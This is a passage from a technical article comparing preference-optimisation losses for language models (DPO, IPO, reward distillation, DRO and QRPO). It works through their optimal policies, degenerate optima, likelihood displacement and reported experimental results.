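The optimal policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)/Z$, matches every score difference, so its loss is zero. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair, so it gives any two responses the same probability ratio as the optimal policy does. Since both policies' probabilities sum to one, the policies are identical.

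The theorem does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, so the scores can come from a regression model or a judge as well as from a model trained on preferences.

Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. The proof would still work with fewer pairs, because the difference between $y_1$ and $y_3$ can be computed from the differences between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and between $y_2$ and $y_3$. But chains of pairs would still have to connect every response the policy could write, and no dataset comes close to connecting them all.

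The condition that rewards are deterministic matters less. If a judge's grades vary from call to call, no policy can bring the loss to zero, but with enough data the policy learns the difference between the judge's average scores. The noise slows training but doesn't change the difference the policy learns, unless the judge's errors consistently favour one kind of response.

### The same loss as ratio matching

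The proof depends on the fact that the ratios between responses determine the whole policy. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, start from this fact instead of from a reward. If annotators prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $p$, the optimal policy under DPO satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

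Neither a reward model nor a partition function appears. In the example, the crowd prefers B 64.6 per cent of the time, so the odds for B are 1.82. Raising the odds to the power $1/\beta = 2$ gives 3.32, which is 0.769 divided by 0.231.

Training then fits one ratio to another. DPO does this by logistic regression. Kim and colleagues show that its loss belongs to a family built from Bregman divergences, which use a convex function to measure the distance between a number and its estimate. Every loss in the family has the same optimum if the policy is flexible enough, but each weights the training pairs differently.

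The odds $p/(1-p)$ can't be computed from a single preference label, so Kim and colleagues rearrange their losses to use only sampled labels. With a scorer, the odds can be computed from the score difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.6 means odds of $e^{0.6}$. The distillation loss is the squared error between the logarithms of the two ratios, multiplied by $\beta^2$ when the ratios are those of the policies themselves.

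Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda, in *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching*, used this approach to derive the loss of *REBEL* (2024), which applies the same squared error in repeated rounds of training. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a fixed set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The squared loss gave twice the reward margin of DPO, where the margin is the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected responses. A wider margin is weaker evidence of a better policy than people preferring its answers would be.

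### Win labels as scores

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, is a special case of the pairwise loss. Give the winner of each pair a score of 1 and the loser 0. Every explicit difference is then 1, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - 1\big)^2\right].$$

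Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write IPO in this form in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. The original version uses a penalty strength $\tau$ and counts each pair in both orders. The target for the log-ratio difference is $1/\tau$ when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. The combined squared error is smallest when the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's by $1/(2\tau)$, so $\beta$ in the formula above equals $2\tau$.

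With the single label "B beat A" at $\beta = 0.5$, IPO sets the log-odds to 2, which gives B a probability of 0.881. The target is finite, but it does not depend on how much better B is, because a win label does not include that information.

If many annotators compare A and B, IPO fits the average label, counting a win for B as 1 and a loss as −1. When B wins 64.6 per cent of the time, the average is 0.29, and B's probability becomes 0.642, compared with 0.769 under DPO. The results differ because IPO maximises the probability of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty, whereas DPO maximises a Bradley–Terry score. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, IPO's target is finite even when the annotators are unanimous.

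Win labels also may not correspond to any set of scores for individual responses. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that pairwise targets correspond to such scores only if, for every three responses A, B and C, the targets for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. Preferences can violate this condition even when they rank the responses consistently.

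Suppose that $y_3$ beat $y_2$ and $y_2$ beat $y_1$. IPO gives each step a target gap of 1, so $y_3$ ends 2 above $y_1$. Adding a comparison in which $y_3$ beat $y_1$, also with a target of 1, makes the targets conflict, and the least-squares solution puts $y_3$ only 1.33 above $y_1$. Fisch and colleagues point out that the new comparison should instead have increased confidence that $y_3$ is better. Targets computed from scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 can't conflict in this way, because the differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, and the first two add up to the third.

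*iREPO* (Le, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses votes to recover some of the missing information. Several human or AI annotators compare every pair among a group of responses. The method estimates each response's strength from these votes, picks the strongest and weakest responses, and uses the log-odds that the strongest would beat the weakest as the target for squared error. A 90 per cent chance of winning gives a target of 2.2, and a 60 per cent chance gives 0.41. But a response that wins every vote has no finite best-fitting strength, so the method needs a cap or some smoothing when annotators agree most.

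### Degenerate optima in DPO

DPO has the same problem with unanimous votes. The Bradley–Terry model can fit a win rate of 100 per cent only with an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. In most preference datasets every pair is unanimous because it has only one label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that annotators prefer 80 per cent of the time. Three annotators would all choose it about half the time.

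Fisch and colleagues showed that a policy minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response more than zero. This assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. Such a policy can make the preferred responses arbitrarily unlikely and put nearly all its probability on text outside the dataset. A larger $\beta$ can slow training's progress towards such a policy, but it does not change what training converges to.

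To see this, add a third response, C, to the example. Let the reference probabilities be 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, and suppose the training data contain only the pair A and B, with B preferred.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gains from A | 0.185 | 0.615 | 0.200 | 0.437 | 0 |
| Both lose to C | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.990 | 0.437 | 0 |
| A eliminated | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | infinite |
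| A eliminated, B nearly so | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 | infinite |

Both policies with the lowest DPO loss give A zero probability, and one of them almost never produces the preferred response. The distillation loss rules out both policies because a finite score difference requires a finite probability ratio. A policy that gives B some probability must therefore give A some too.

However, the distillation loss is also zero for the second policy, which has moved nearly all its probability to C. The loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of its probabilities for A and B, and it doesn't use C's score. Fisch and colleagues describe distillation as avoiding DPO's degenerate optima, which is true of optima with zero probabilities. Their theorem excludes the second policy only because it assumes that the data also contain pairs with C.

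*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) explains this gap in another way. It replaces the KL penalty with one that counts only the responses in the dataset, and shows that the altered problem leads to the same DPO loss but can have very different solutions. If some response outside the dataset scores at least as well as those inside it, the best policy cuts every response in the dataset to at most $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of its reference probability. This is because the term $\pi \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is lowest at $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}/e$, and the freed probability can move to responses outside the dataset without a penalty.

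The same argument applies to squared error on score differences, because the altered problem changes the implicit reward of both responses by the same amount. Score distillation on a fixed dataset therefore determines how the policy divides probability between the two responses in each pair, but not the pair's total probability.

### How preferred responses lose probability

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of both responses. Training could in principle avoid it, since the first policy in the table has the same distillation loss as the second. Fisch and colleagues showed why DPO training tends to cause displacement, using a simple policy that chooses each word independently.

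Suppose that the vocabulary has only the words "the", "film", "was", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first. Annotators prefer "the film was good" to "the film was bad". The responses share three words, so gradient descent on their difference only raises the weight of "good" and lowers the weight of "bad". Raising "good" also takes probability from "the", "film" and "was", which the preferred response needs. At $\beta = 0.5$ the probabilities change as follows:

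| Implicit reward gap | "the film was good" | "the film was bad" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 0.6 | 0.0022 | 0.0007 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.0000002 | 0.57 |

The probability of the preferred response rises a little at first and then collapses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a similar pattern for DPO: the log-probability of the preferred response rises slowly and then declines, while that of the rejected response falls throughout.

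DPO continues down the rows of the table. Distillation with a score gap of 0.6 stops at the second row, where the preferred response is more likely than it was at the start. With a score gap of 3, distillation would stop at the last row, where the preferred response has lost 96 per cent of its probability. The target therefore has to be moderate relative to $\beta$ as well as finite, and a Bradley–Terry reward model trained too long on single comparisons produces gaps that are too large.

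Real language models account for word order, so their probabilities don't collapse onto one repeated word this easily. But the similarity of the two responses seems to matter in practice. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies that attribute displacement to pairs with similar responses, and others in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. In mathematics, a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by only a few symbols, and few other responses are correct, so any probability the preferred solution loses is likely to go to a wrong one.

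Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF avoids the worst of this because its reward model underfits. Infinite score gaps would fit the labels best, but regularisation keeps the reward model's scores finite, and the policy is trained on those scores. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. Score distillation uses one again, so its score gaps can be limited before the policy is trained on them.

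Developers can also stop DPO long before it reaches a degenerate optimum. Tang and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and related losses on win labels and found similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference after tuning $\beta$ for each. This suggests that replacing the logistic loss with squared error does little on its own, and that any advantage of distillation must come from the scores.

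### Pessimistic distillation

A policy that matches a reward model's scores also copies its mistakes. Fisch and colleagues address this with a set $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models. They look for the policy that does best under whichever member of the set is least favourable to it:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

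Subtracting the reference policy's average score removes the arbitrary offset of each reward model, which would otherwise decide which one was least favourable.

For a single reward model $r$ with optimal policy $\pi_r$, the maximum of this expression is $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_r)$. In the running example, it is $0.585 - 0.5 = 0.085$, the maximum of the original objective minus the reference's average score. This divergence is called the *forward* KL divergence, and its arguments are in the opposite order from those in the penalty. The paper's second theorem states that the pessimistic solution is the policy $\pi_r$ with the smallest forward divergence from the reference.

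Suppose a second reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. Its optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.599, with a value of only 0.010. The pessimistic solution is this more cautious policy. Both models score B higher, so the policy still moves towards B, but only as far as is optimal under the model with the smaller score difference.

The theorem can fail when the models disagree about which response is better. Its proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which requires the set of models to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose the first model scores B 0.6 higher than A, and the second scores A 0.2 higher than B. Applied to just these two models, the theorem selects the second model's policy, which gives A a probability of 0.599. Under the first model, that policy has a value of −0.069, which is worse than the reference policy's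 value of 0. One weighted average of the two models scores A and B equally, and when the set includes it, the theorem correctly selects the reference policy.

For training, Fisch and colleagues turn the theorem into a loss with a penalty of strength $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pdistill}} = \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

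For each small batch of pairs, the policy trains on whichever reward model it already matches best. With a single reward model, the minimum has no effect, but the forward KL term remains. This term provably makes training implicitly pessimistic over all reward models whose score differences lie within some distance of the original's.

The forward term also penalises changes that the pairwise loss misses. It is the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over responses sampled from the reference, so it becomes large when the policy gives any of them very low probability. In the example with C, the policy that moved nearly everything to C has a forward divergence of 3.32, compared with 0.136 for the policy that left C alone. Both have zero distillation loss, so even a small $\gamma$ gives the second policy a lower total loss. In the paper's training runs, adding the term to DPO and to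 distillation reduced the fall in probability of both preferred and rejected responses.

### Results with biased preference data

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, to see what happens when a preference dataset has a misleading pattern. They used length as the pattern.

They first trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences and used it to relabel every pair. The longer summary, meaning one with at least 10 per cent more tokens, won in 61 per cent of the relabelled pairs. From these data they drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The oracle also scored the final policies' summaries, so the same model provided both the training labels and the measure of success.

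For the ensemble, they drew five subsets from each training set and trained a reward model on each subset. The longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 per cent of the time in the five subsets. All the reward models and policies started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. They tuned $\beta$ separately for each method.

Every method improved on the starting model at every level of bias. The differences between methods depended on the direction of the bias:

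- **Longer summaries won half the time or less.** Single-model distillation, with or without the forward KL term, and the ensemble all beat DPO and IPO ($p < 0.01$). The ensemble was generally the best. These are the harder cases, because the data favour short summaries more than the oracle does.
- **Longer summaries won more than 60 per cent of the time.** Distillation from one reward model, without the forward KL term, did best and again beat DPO and IPO significantly.

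DPO with an added forward KL term but no reward model did no better than the distillation methods. This supports the view that the reward model's scores matter more than the KL term.

The ensemble may have succeeded in the harder cases because it gave the policy access to scores without the bias of its own training set. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy most often matched reward models from subsets that favoured long ones, and vice versa. But this variety was built in deliberately, with length already known to be the problem. An ensemble made from checkpoints of one reward model's training run brought no gains. A developer who doesn't know which pattern is misleading can't construct the more useful kind of ensemble so directly.

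The design also favours distillation because the labels came from a reward model, and another reward model should reproduce them more easily than the judgements of many people who disagree. The reported error bars reflect the limited number of test summaries, not differences between training runs, although pilot studies suggested that the random seed made little difference.

Based on the reported speeds and numbers of chips, training one policy took about 890 chip-hours and training one reward model took about 130. Training an ensemble of five reward models therefore adds roughly three-quarters of the compute used to train the policy.

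### Results without added bias

The gains were much smaller on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, which had no added bias. On this dataset, Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the responses of two policies at a time.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble vs. starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Single-model distillation vs. starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO vs. starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
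| Ensemble vs. DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Single-model distillation vs. DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

The ensemble won 1.6 percentage points more often than DPO against the starting model. Distillation from one reward model did almost as well, but when compared directly with DPO, it won exactly as often as it lost. On data like these, a developer who already has a preference dataset gains little by training a reward model on it and distilling the scores, since DPO and distillation both learn from the same labels. A reward model trained on other or better data could add information that DPO doesn't have, but this experiment did not test that.

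## Squared error on the score of a single response

A pairwise loss needs two scored responses to the same prompt, but most user feedback concerns a single response. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are cheaper and far more plentiful than comparisons, which usually come from paid raters. A pointwise loss can use these clicks. It also sets a target for the probability of each response, whereas a pairwise loss sets only the ratio of the two probabilities, so both can fall.

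The difficulty is the partition function. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives the implicit reward that a single response should have, $r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$. The pointwise squared-error loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\right].$$

With only one response, the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not cancel, and it acts as a threshold. Responses should become more likely than under the reference policy if they score above it, and less likely if they score below it. In the running example the threshold is 0.585, so the probability of A, which scores 0.2, should fall from 0.5 to 0.231, and the probability of B, which scores 0.8, should rise to 0.769.

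### Leaving out the constant

In *UNA*, Wang and colleagues train without the constant and match $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the score itself. Their derivation uses the log-sum inequality. For non-negative numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$ with sums $a$ and $b$,

$$\sum_i a_i \log \frac{a_i}{b_i} \ge a \log \frac{a}{b},$$

with equality only when the ratio $a_i/b_i$ is the same for every $i$. Let $a_i$ be the policy's probability of a response and $b_i$ its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. The left side, multiplied by $-\beta$, is then the KL-regularised objective, which reaches its maximum when

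$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

for some constant $\lambda$. Solving for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log \lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the last term.

But $\lambda$ can't be chosen freely, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, which forces $\lambda = Z(x)$. Wang and colleagues derive this in an appendix, and in the main text they acknowledge that the case $Z(x) = 1$ is a "strict subset" of the form that DPO uses. They add that $Z(x) = 1$ exactly when the reward has the form $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Any policy's implicit reward meets this condition, because summing $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over all responses gives one. However, the scores in the loss come from people, a reward model or a judge, so their $Z$ need not equal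 one.

If every score is at least 0 and some are positive, no policy can match them all. To do so, it would have to give each response a probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. Each of these values is at least the reference probability and some are larger, so they sum to more than one. In the example, they are 0.746 for A and 2.477 for B.

No policy can then fit both scores exactly. With equal weight on both responses, the uncorrected loss is lowest when A has a probability of 0.355 and B has 0.645. The gap between their implicit rewards is then 0.30, half the gap between their scores. The average loss is 0.295, compared with 0.340 for the untrained reference policy and 0.342 for the optimal policy, which maximises the KL-regularised objective. By this measure, the optimal policy is slightly worse than the reference policy.

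Centring the scores repairs much of the damage:

| Scores in the loss | True $\beta \log Z$ | Constant subtracted | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.585 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.645 |
| −0.3, 0.3 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.256 | 0.744 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.231 | 0.769 |

The constant that remains after centring grows as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.231 for the same two centred scores, so centring is a poor substitute for the correction when the penalty is weak.

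Wang and colleagues normalise scores before training so that explicit and implicit rewards have similar ranges, but a single shift for the whole dataset cannot make $Z$ equal one on every prompt. Suppose the reference policy's answers nearly all score about 0.9 on an easy prompt and about 0.1 on a hard one. The thresholds are then close to 0.9 and 0.1. With a shared threshold of 0.5, training would raise the probability of an ordinary answer to the easy prompt and lower that of an unusually good answer to the hard one.

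The two-response example makes the conflict look sharper than it usually is, because A and B share all the probability. If each had a reference probability of one in a million, the policy could bring the uncorrected loss to zero by making A 1.5 times as likely and B five times as likely, taking the extra probability from responses outside the dataset. The gap between A and B would then be correct, but A would gain probability even if nearly everything else the reference policy writes is better. With non-negative scores, training on the uncorrected loss therefore resembles supervised fine-tuning on every response in the dataset, with a stronger push towards the higher-scoring ones. This can still be useful, and policies trained this way beat DPO on most of the benchmarks in *UNA*.

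### Learning the constant

Richemond and colleagues keep the constant and learn it. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), trains a value function $V(x)$ alongside the policy to predict $\beta \log Z(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

They prove that the optimal policy, paired with $V(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$, is the only minimiser if the data cover every response the reference policy can generate and no others. The loss is zero only if $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp((r - V)/\beta)$ for every response, and these probabilities sum to one only if $V$ equals $\beta \log Z$. The uncorrected targets are impossible to reach because they don't meet this requirement.

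For a fixed policy, the best $V(x)$ is the average difference between the score and the implicit reward over the data. Before training, all implicit rewards are zero, so the best $V$ in the example is the average score, 0.5, and the targets for A and B are the centred scores, −0.3 and 0.3. As the policy learns, $V$ rises to 0.585 and the targets settle at −0.385 and 0.215. Centring the scores therefore gives the same targets as DRO at the start of training, but does not adjust them as the policy changes.

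In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a value function only reduces noise. In DRO, removing it changes what the policy learns, because the responses come from a fixed dataset and not from the policy itself. Richemond and colleagues limit the possible damage with a bound. If training holds $V$ at some wrong value and produces a policy $\pi_V$, then for every response

$$\left|\log \frac{\pi_V(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right| \le \frac{2}{\beta} \max_{y'} \left|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x) - V(x)\big)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_V(y' \mid x)}{\mu(y' \mid x)}\right)\right|.$$

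Here $V^{\pi_V}$ is the best value function for that policy, and $\mu$ is the distribution of responses in the data. The bound is zero if $V$ is right or if the data contain each response as often as the policy generates it. Omitting the constant, as in *UNA*, is the same as setting $V$ to 0. In the example, the best value for the resulting policy is 0.522, and the bound is about 0.61. The largest actual error is in A's log-probability, which is 0.43 too high.

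The uniqueness theorem assumes many responses per prompt. With one response per prompt, which is the case DRO is meant for, the loss on that prompt is zero if both $V(x)$ equals the score and the policy doesn't change. A high score could mean that the response was good or that the prompt was easy, and the value network can only distinguish these by generalising from similar prompts.

With the best $V$ for each policy, the DRO loss becomes the variance, across responses to one prompt, of the score minus the implicit reward. With two responses per prompt, minimising this variance is the same as minimising the pairwise loss, the squared error on score differences. Richemond and colleagues tried a version without a value network that computes the variance across a batch of different prompts. It improved on the starting model but did worse than the version with a value network.

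In their main experiments, they fine-tuned two sizes of T5, an older Google language model, on UltraFeedback scores normalised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They compared DRO with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from yes-or-no labels and assumes one constant for all the prompts in a batch. They labelled a response as good if its score was above the batch average. PaLM 2, acting as judge, preferred DRO's answers in 63.4 per cent of comparisons at 770 million parameters and in 57.5 per cent at 3 billion.

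These results do not isolate the effect of the value function, because DRO learned from scores and KTO only from labels. KTO also did best at the largest of the three penalty strengths they tried, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. A test of DRO's own components, with shorter training, is more informative:

| Version of DRO | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Separate value network, separate values | 76.6% |
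| Separate value network, one value per batch | 72.1% |
| Network shared with the policy, separate values | 55.5% |
| Network shared with the policy, one value per batch | 57.6% |

Letting the constant vary helped only when a second network learned it. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers few tasks and small models. They do not compare their method with DPO or another pairwise method.

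### Making the constant computable

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, needs no second network because it changes the scores so that the constant $Z(x)$ has a known value. $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference policy's responses, so two prompts with the same distribution of scores have the same $Z$, even if their responses differ. This average is the moment generating function of the scores, evaluated at $1/\beta$, which has a known formula for many standard distributions.

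Real scores rarely follow a standard distribution, but their ranks do. QRPO works as follows:

1. Before training, sample $n$ responses to each prompt from the reference policy and score them.
2. Replace the score of each training response with the share of reference responses that score no higher. This share is its *quantile reward*:

$$r_q(x,y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{r(x,y_j) \le r(x,y)\}.$$

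3. Treat the quantile rewards of the reference policy's responses as uniform between 0 and 1. If scores are continuous and $n$ is large, this is correct by definition, since 30 per cent of responses rank in the bottom 30 per cent.
4. Average $\exp(t/\beta)$ over the uniform distribution to get the partition function, which is now the same for every prompt:

$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

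5. Train on the pointwise loss with these values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r_q(x,y) - \beta \log Z_q - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\right].$$

In their code, Matrenok and colleagues drop the $-1$ from $Z_q$, so the constant becomes $1 + \beta \log \beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ both versions round to 0.770, but at $\beta = 0.5$ the approximation gives 0.653 instead of 0.581, so it suits only small values of $\beta$.

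The training responses can come from any source, including the reference samples from the first step. At $\beta = 0.1$ the targets are:

| Quantile reward | Target implicit reward | Target change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.32 | divided by 24 |
| 0.77 | 0 | none |
| 0.91 | 0.14 | multiplied by 4 |
| 1 | 0.23 | multiplied by 10 |

No response can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. For small $\beta$, the best policy under quantile rewards is close to best-of-$N$ sampling with $N = 1/\beta + 1$, which draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. At $\beta = 0.1$, $N$ is 11.

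The threshold rises as $\beta$ falls. Among responses sampled from the reference policy, only the top 23 per cent should gain probability at $\beta = 0.1$, the top 5 per cent at $\beta = 0.01$ and the top 1 per cent at $\beta = 0.001$. Matrenok and colleagues saw this pattern on a preference dataset where the average quantile was about 0.91 for preferred responses and 0.45 for rejected ones. Training raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones at $\beta = 0.1$, but lowered both at values from 0.0001 to 0.01.

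Both probabilities can therefore fall even when training works as intended. At $\beta = 0.01$, a response at the 91st percentile is below the threshold, so the optimal policy lowers its probability and raises that of better responses. Unlike a pairwise loss, this loss specifies how far each response's probability should fall, but it still does not determine which responses outside the dataset gain the freed probability.

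QRPO removes the error in estimating $Z$ but introduces an error in estimating the quantile. For a response whose true quantile is $q$, the estimate from $n$ reference samples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. With ten samples and $q = 0.9$, this is 0.095. Dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ gives an error of 0.95 in the target log-probability, or a factor of about 2.6 in the probability. When $\beta$ is small and the rewards have a long upper tail, estimating $Z$ directly would produce a much larger error.

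When scores are bounded and $\beta$ is large, estimating $\beta \log Z$ can be more accurate than estimating a response's quantile. In the running example, ten reference samples give an estimate of $\beta \log Z$ with an error of about 0.085, whereas the same number would give the quantile of a median response on a continuous scale with an error of 0.158. A developer can then estimate $\beta \log Z$ by sampling and keep the original scores.

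### Results on chat

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three pairwise methods: DPO, REBEL and SimPO. Like DPO, SimPO learns from preference labels, but it replaces the log-ratio to the reference policy with the response's average log-probability per token.

They trained 225 models with each method. For chat, they combined two starting models, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, with two datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. Each combination had 54 runs, covering three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and six ways of preparing the data. The other nine runs were for a coding task. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the scores and, in most settings, the preference labels for DPO and SimPO. They chose the best model for each method on validation prompts and reported results on separate test prompts.

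The table shows how often a judge preferred each method's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, after a statistical adjustment for length:

| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
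| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO led or tied in every row, but its lead was clear only with Llama. Without the length adjustment, Mistral did better with SimPO than with QRPO on Magpie-Air (49.9 against 46.6 per cent), and better with DPO than with QRPO on UltraFeedback (39.0 against 36.7 per cent). QRPO trains on the ranks of the unadjusted ArmoRM score, but it did not have the highest average on that score for any of the four combinations of model and dataset. SimPO had the highest average with Llama, although the difference on Magpie-Air was negligible, and DPO had the highest with Mistral.

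The settings behind the best results also complicate the explanation. On Magpie-Air, QRPO used one reference response per prompt, so the quantile reward was always 0 or 1. Each target was therefore a hard label showing only whether the training response scored at least as high as one sample from the reference policy. No single label contains the true quantile, though the average over many comparisons still reflects it.

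The best Llama model on Magpie-Air also used $\beta = 0.0003$. At this value, the target implicit reward was 0.0024 for a response that won its comparison and −0.998 for one that lost, so training initially pushed losing responses down about 400 times as strongly as it pushed winning ones up. To reach its target, a losing response's probability would have to fall by a factor of $e^{3300}$. Training fell far short of this target, and the selected model came from about a fifth of the way through the run.

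Matrenok and colleagues call such training aggressive. The policy improves quickly and later degrades sharply, because lowering the probability of almost everything gives no control over what becomes more likely instead. They consider this setting unsuitable for general-purpose models and recommend a larger $\beta$ with several rounds of training. The policy with the strongest chat results stopped so far from the minimum of the loss that a proof about that minimum explains little about it, and its results are weak evidence that the exact constant was responsible.

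Performance rose steadily with the number of reference samples when the training responses came from the reference policy itself. When they came from a stronger model, one or three samples were nearly enough, since most of these responses ranked near the top anyway.

Each configuration was trained only once, and the reported error ranges for rewards come from repeated sampling of the finished models, not from repeated training. The experiments also leave out DRO, which has no open implementation, so they don't directly compare learning the constant with computing it.

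### Results on code

The coding task used problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, and scored each solution by the share of test cases it passed. For each training problem, the starting model wrote 20 solutions. These served as the reference samples for QRPO and as ten pairs for the other methods. The average pass rates on the test problems were:

| Method | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
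| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuned on correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

On the validation problems, DPO scored 31.7 per cent and QRPO 31.6 per cent. The test and validation sets each have only about 110 problems, so the 2.5-point difference on the test set is weak evidence at most. QRPO's lead over REBEL is larger, at 6.6 points on the test set and 1.5 on the validation set. Since REBEL also uses the numerical pass rates, access to scores alone cannot explain QRPO's result.

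Pass rates also violate the assumption that scores are continuous, because many solutions to one problem may tie. Suppose all 20 reference solutions to a hard problem fail every test. Each scores no lower than the other 19, so each has a quantile reward of 1. The loss then treats these failed solutions as top-ranked and raises their probability. Removing problems whose reference scores are all equal, or counting ties as half, would avoid this.

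### Length bias

Matrenok and colleagues also tested whether the policies had learned to favour length. They compared the implicit reward of each answer a trained policy wrote with the answer's length relative to the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. With DPO and SimPO, longer answers tended to have higher implicit rewards. SimPO's answers were shorter overall than DPO's, but the trend was as strong. The trend was much weaker with QRPO and REBEL.

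Their explanation is that ArmoRM's training was designed to counteract length bias, and that its numeric scores preserve this correction while preference labels lose it. REBEL's result supports this explanation. Because REBEL uses a pairwise loss, its result also suggests that the benefit comes from training on scores rather than from the pointwise loss.

A policy's answers can be long even when the trend among them is weak. On UltraFeedback, the Llama model trained with QRPO won 65.6 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons before the length adjustment and 49.8 per cent after it, so much of its unadjusted advantage seems to come from longer answers.

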